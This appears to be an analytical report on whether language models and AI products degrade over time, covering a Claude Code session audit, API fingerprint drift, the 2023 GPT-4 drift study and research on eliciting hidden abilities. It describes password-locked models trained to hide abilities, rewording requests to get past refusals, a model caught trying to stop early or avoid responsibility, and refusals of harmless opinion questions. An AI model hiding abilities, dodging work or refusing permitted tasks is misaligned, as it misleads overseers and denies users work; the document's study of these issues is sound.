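The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted on GitHub an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April 2026. benvanik (2026) published the text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from the poster's own data. Up to 12 February, the model read 6.6 files for each edit. From 8 to 23 March it read 2.0, and the share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to a third.

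The audit was right that the service had changed. Anthropic had lowered the default effort, and the deletion bug was also active in the last week of the data. In *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely matched the three causes Anthropic gave, although the company had not confirmed every claim.

The audit's main explanation was probably wrong. It linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from the saved transcripts, which Anthropic introduced gradually between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the change affected only the display. The audit's own data support him. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and in the 7,146 blocks where the reasoning was visible, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the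 reasoning, so the length of hidden reasoning could be estimated too. The estimated median was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

The large fall in reasoning length, from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to about 720 in late February, came before any of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny pointed to the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which introduced adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. The audit's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, so it may be comparing two models that reason differently. Shorter reasoning from a new model does not by itself mean worse work.

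The user's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March. The number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the second, before Opus 4.6 launched. The baseline is also small: the published percentages imply about 1,160 edits up to 12 February and nearly 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. A script that caught the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to that behavior, so it may not have been running earlier.

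Adaptive thinking remains a plausible cause of some of the trouble. In another reply, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already at high effort, and suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Anthropic's published list of causes does not include this problem, so it may be incomplete, as the company's first list in 2025 was.

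### What a dated snapshot fixes

Comparing dated snapshots, as Chen and colleagues did, works only if each snapshot's name keeps referring to the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis checked this using system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returned with each answer and described as identifying the server configuration behind it.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four were dated snapshots and two were moving names. They sent the same prompt every time from the same account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 returned the fewest different fingerprints, 37, and the moving name gpt-4.1 returned the most, 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under its name.

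The requests were identical, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. But a fingerprint is a label OpenAI attaches to an answer, and the company has not published exactly what makes it change. Two servers with different software or hardware can run the same weights and give answers that are identical or differ only through tiny rounding errors. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and counting fingerprints doesn't show whether the differences are material. To find out, one would have to group the answers by fingerprint and check whether they differ more between groups than within them.

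Other evidence suggests that the differences may usually be small. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the probabilities behind the answers in an earlier period and found no change in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A steady rotation among many similar servers would fit both results. But the faults at Anthropic in 2025 show that servers can make a model's answers worse even when its weights have not changed. A snapshot can at best fix the weights, so a careful tester also records the date, provider, settings and full prompt.

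### Denials of deliberate degradation

Since the rumors about GPT-4 in 2023, users have suspected companies of weakening models to save computing power. Anthropic denied this in both of its incidents, writing in 2025 that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The 2026 denial is true only if "models" excludes the product's settings. Anthropic chose to lower Claude Code's default effort even though its tests had shown that this would make the output slightly worse. The model itself was no weaker, since users could restore the old setting, but those who kept the new default got a worse service.

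Anthropic's reasons for the change are harder to check. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny cited complaints about the number of tokens Claude used, while Anthropic's later account put more weight on the long waits. The company told Axios that a shortage of computing power had nothing to do with it (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). But it acknowledged in a statement to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026). Less reasoning saves computing power whatever the motive, so we can't tell from the outputs why the company made the change.

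If Anthropic were rationing reasoning at busy times, the amount of reasoning should vary with the time of day. Laurenzo's audit tested this, with mixed results. After 8 March, the estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside US West Coast working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected. But it was shortest at about 5 pm and 7 pm, which the audit attributed to heavy internet use. Because the logs came from one user, these evening dips could equally reflect the kind of work that user did at those hours.

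Outsiders can check the harness more easily than the servers. They can see the default effort, compare versions of the program and read its system prompt. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user still found lines in the prompt telling the model to be brief after Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limit, although these may have been separate from the limit. Users mostly have to take the company's word about the weights, the routing and the server load. Anthropic's explanations were detailed and embarrassing, which is some evidence of good faith, and they fit many of the symptoms, but they do not rule out further causes.

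In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its capabilities without informing the user. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it backed down, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. By 11 June it had made the safeguards visible, according to an update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026). Limits imposed for safety do not contradict Anthropic's 2025 denial, which concerned demand and server load, but they are difficult to reconcile with its broader promise never to degrade models intentionally.

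Proving which part changed would require the provider's cooperation. Ristea and Mavroudis propose running models on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the weights and configuration that produced it. Without such signatures, outsiders can only send test prompts and compare the answers, and a provider that recognizes the prompts could tune a changed service to answer them as before. They therefore suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing those regularly, while publishing the rest so that others can repeat the check.

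## Testing whether an ability is lost or only not shown

Once chance, the servers and the harness have been ruled out, only the weights can explain a drop in a model's score. The model may still be as able as before, because a test records only what it did with one prompt and one group of settings. To find out whether it is, a tester asks the same questions under different conditions.

### Trying to recover the old score

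It makes sense to try the cheapest remedies first:

1. Strip out any formatting that breaks the grader, and grade the saved answers again.
2. Reword the prompt, preferably in several ways.
3. Make the model write out its steps, and check that it did.
4. Allow several attempts at each question.
5. Restore the old settings, such as the temperature, the system prompt or the reasoning effort.
6. Where the provider allows it, fine-tune the model briefly on some correct examples.

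If one of these remedies restores the score, the model still had the ability, unless the remedy itself supplied the answers. If none of them does, the ability may be gone, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Testers should also try the same remedies on the old version, because trying twenty prompts on the new model and only one on the old would favor the new one.

Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times in *n* tries, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 4 correct answers in 64 tries, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 42%.

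A model that fails a problem on one attempt may still be able to solve it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but solved after further training. Without that training, the model still solved each problem at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts.

Repeated attempts are useless for yes-or-no questions, though, because a tossed coin gives the right answer at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Even in open-ended mathematics, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. In one set of school problems, the base model (the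 model before any training beyond pre-training) had solved 25 of these, and it had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Fine-tuning is probably the strongest remedy on the list. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* on models known to have hidden abilities, because they had been trained to show some abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully restore a hidden ability without the password. It could also restore other abilities, including some locked with different passwords.

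If fine-tuning on good demonstrations fails to restore an ability, the model is more likely to have lost it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it never had. One way to check for this is to give the same examples to a similar model that lacks the ability and see whether it learns as quickly.

### GPT-4's code and its happy numbers

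GPT-4's coding score in the 2023 study needed only the first remedy. In March, 52% of its answers to the 50 LeetCode problems ran and passed the site's tests exactly as delivered, but in June only 10% did. The June model had started to put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology that the July version of the paper had not checked whether the code was correct.

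In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything but the code from the answers and tested them again. March GPT-4 stayed at 52% and June GPT-4 rose to 70%. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)* had already relayed an outsider's regrade with the same result, 26 problems solved in March and 35 in June. A gain of nine problems out of 50 could be luck (it is about 1.9 standard errors), but neither regrade shows a decline. The June model did ignore the prompt's instruction to give only code.

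The happy-number results are harder to interpret. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers there were in a short interval.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Accuracy, steps not requested | Accuracy, steps requested | Average answer length, steps requested |
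|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% | 2,163.5 characters |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% | 10.0 characters |

March GPT-4 could evidently do the task by writing out its steps, but there is little sign that either version could do it without them. June GPT-4 usually answered "one". About one number in seven in the study's range is happy, and the intervals covered six to ten numbers, so a program that always answered "one" would be right roughly a third of the time. The rise from 27.0% to 32.0% is therefore no evidence of better counting, and at 1.7 standard errors it may be due to chance.

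The missing steps are part of the calculation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), which supplied the study's primes, argues that testing whether a number is prime takes too many successive operations for a model to do in a single generation step. The argument relies on standard conjectures in complexity theory and applies only to sufficiently large numbers. If the argument is right, a model that replies "[No]" at once has skipped the test rather than done it badly.

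The obvious next experiment was to find a prompt that made June GPT-4 write out its steps on the two number tasks and score it again. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of this. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without a request for steps, but June GPT-4 did not write out its steps when asked. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the model had stopped showing its reasoning "for reasons that are not clear".

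CryptoSlate's *Benchmarking ChatGPT's capabilities against alternatives* describes one of two informal tests that came closer to showing whether the ability was lost. The June model first answered that 17077 was not prime. When asked to show its working, it eventually gave up and repeated the wrong answer. CryptoSlate concluded that the task was beyond GPT-4, but one number is too little evidence for that.

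A GitHub user, m9e, ran 100 of the primes at temperature zero, with a system message that called the model an expert mathematician and careful reasoner. June GPT-4 got about 60% right, compared with 2.4% in the original study. But all the numbers were prime, so the new settings may only have weakened the model's bias towards answering "composite", and m9e does not mention whether the model wrote out any steps.

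The update is unlikely to have removed GPT-4's ability to work step by step altogether. The LangChain agent that answered the Wikipedia questions has a model alternate between reasoning and searching, and June GPT-4 did much better in it than March GPT-4. It is still unknown whether the June model could count happy numbers.

### Refusals and ignored instructions

Two of the other falls came from GPT-4 refusing more questions. It answered 21% of the sensitive questions directly in March and 5% in June. The service was not supposed to answer these questions, so the fall was probably an intended improvement. When Chen and colleagues reworded the requests to get around the refusals, the June version answered 31% of them, down from 78% in March. So it could still answer at least some of the questions it refused when they were asked plainly.

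On the opinion polls, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March version picked an answer, while the June version called the question subjective and said it had no personal opinions. Choosing one of the listed options takes very little skill, so there is no reason to think the model had lost the ability to do it.

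The researchers attributed many of the changes to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions, which might itself be a lost ability. Their most dramatic result is weak evidence of such a decline. When told to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, but the June version did use the brackets and failed only because it capitalized the first letter.

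Combined instructions are a better candidate for a real loss, because the model attempted the task and got it wrong. June GPT-4 could add a comma to each word, remove quotation marks or capitalize letters about as well as before. When it had to both remove quotation marks and add commas, its score fell by 24 points, and it tended to put a comma after every character. Clearer wording might still have fixed this, but the study did not report trying it.

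### Whether later training adds or removes abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable, partly because they assumed that capabilities come from pre-training and that fine-tuning can only "elicit and suppress" them. Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea on open models, mostly by studying reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

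Some of the results support them. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through this training. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. The training seemed to make good solutions more likely without adding new kinds of solutions.

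This result depends on how one counts successes and on the size of the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that training helped at every number of attempts. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a base model with 7 billion parameters caught up with its trained version on a competition mathematics test, but one with 32 billion never did.

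The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions in pre-training. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of them.

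*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that the model only learned to combine skills it already had, but still calls the result a new ability. Its reason is that the base model lacked the complex chains of reasoning that the training built from simpler steps. That seems right for judging a service, since a user who needs the puzzles solved now gets solutions that no prompt had produced in 128 tries.

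Later training can add abilities, but it may also remove them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one model in two ways on the same 200 problems. One copy imitated expert solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. They then gave the original and both copies 64 tries at each of 100 questions that needed two linked searches. The original solved 77 and the reinforcement copy 81. The imitation copy solved 73, losing seven that the original could solve and gaining three.

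These numbers are small, and a model that rarely solves a problem may miss it in 64 tries by bad luck. On 100 mathematics problems, which neither kind of training covered, the reinforcement copy lost three and gained three. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. The comparison between the two copies gives stronger evidence, because the reinforcement copy solved nine linked-search questions that the imitation copy could not, and the reverse happened only once. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. So the method of later training probably affects what a model can do, but it is less certain that imitation removed abilities the original had.

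The premise is too strong as a general rule. It may still have been right about GPT-4 between March and June 2023, since a modest update aimed at style and safety need not add or remove much ability. These experiments used far smaller models, and OpenAI did not publish what it had trained GPT-4 on in those months, so only a test of the ability itself could have settled whether the premise held.

### What it means to have a capability

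These tests depend on what counts as having an ability. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program that picks tokens at random will eventually write any given proof. In practice, a claim about capability needs a limit on the number of attempts, and "can solve it within 64 tries" is a different claim from "can solve it reliably".

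Many philosophers think that a person is able to do something if they would succeed if they tried. It is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, but there is a workable substitute. We can count an answer as an attempt at a task if it would change when the task changed and stay the same when only the wording changed. The model then has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some suitable conditions.

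By this standard, most of June GPT-4's answers about primes were not attempts. It answered "[No]" whatever the number was, so those answers don't show whether it could do the task. The same is true of its refusals to give opinions. The standard also rules out accidental successes. For example, March GPT-4's "[Yes]" to a prime doesn't count if it would have said the same about any hard number.

The account is hard to apply when training has suppressed an ability so thoroughly that no prompt brings it out, because it depends on whether the model would succeed if it tried, and no prompt can make it try. If ten fine-tuning examples restored the ability, a company with access to the weights could reasonably say that the model still had it, but the ability would be lost to a customer who can only send prompts.

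It can also be unclear which system has the ability. In CryptoSlate's test, ChatGPT identified 17077 as prime on the first try when it could run code, but that was an ability of the model and a Python interpreter together. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, an agent must look up the name of a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. If the harness allows only one search, extra attempts won't replace the second search, though the model might be able to answer without it.

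A product can fail to show an ability that its model still has. For example, a filter could block every answer of a certain kind even though the weights could still produce such answers. During the Claude Code faults of 2026, the product got worse at long tasks although, by Anthropic's account, the API was unaffected. Anyone who claims that "the model got worse" should therefore specify whether they mean the weights or the whole product.

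### When the distinction matters

As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, this distinction may matter little to someone whose software stopped working. Day-to-day operation depends on the model's behavior. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks usually report either a single run or whether a model eventually succeeds in several. Neither guarantees the same result every time. A model that completes a job 70% of the time will succeed at least once in five runs 99.8% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 17% of the time. A company that runs the job unattended needs the second figure, and an ability that appears only with retries may be no use to it.

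The distinction matters when the company decides what to do next. If the model has only put extra marks around its code, a line of software can remove them. If a new prompt restores the old results, changing the prompt costs less than switching to another provider. But if reasonable attempts to elicit the ability have failed, further work on prompts may be wasted, and the company should consider an older snapshot or a different model.

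If an update only suppressed an ability, developers may be able to restore it with a little more training, but if the ability is lost, they might have to go back to an earlier version. Zhai and colleagues write that developers should put more effort into pre-training and data if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, but that better reinforcement learning is worth pursuing if it creates new ones.

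The distinction matters most in safety testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, as GPT-4's answers to the reworded questions showed. Greenblatt and colleagues studied hidden abilities because developers need to know what a model could do for someone determined to draw them out. A single successful elicitation proves that a dangerous ability is present, but testers cannot prove that it is absent, however many attempts fail.
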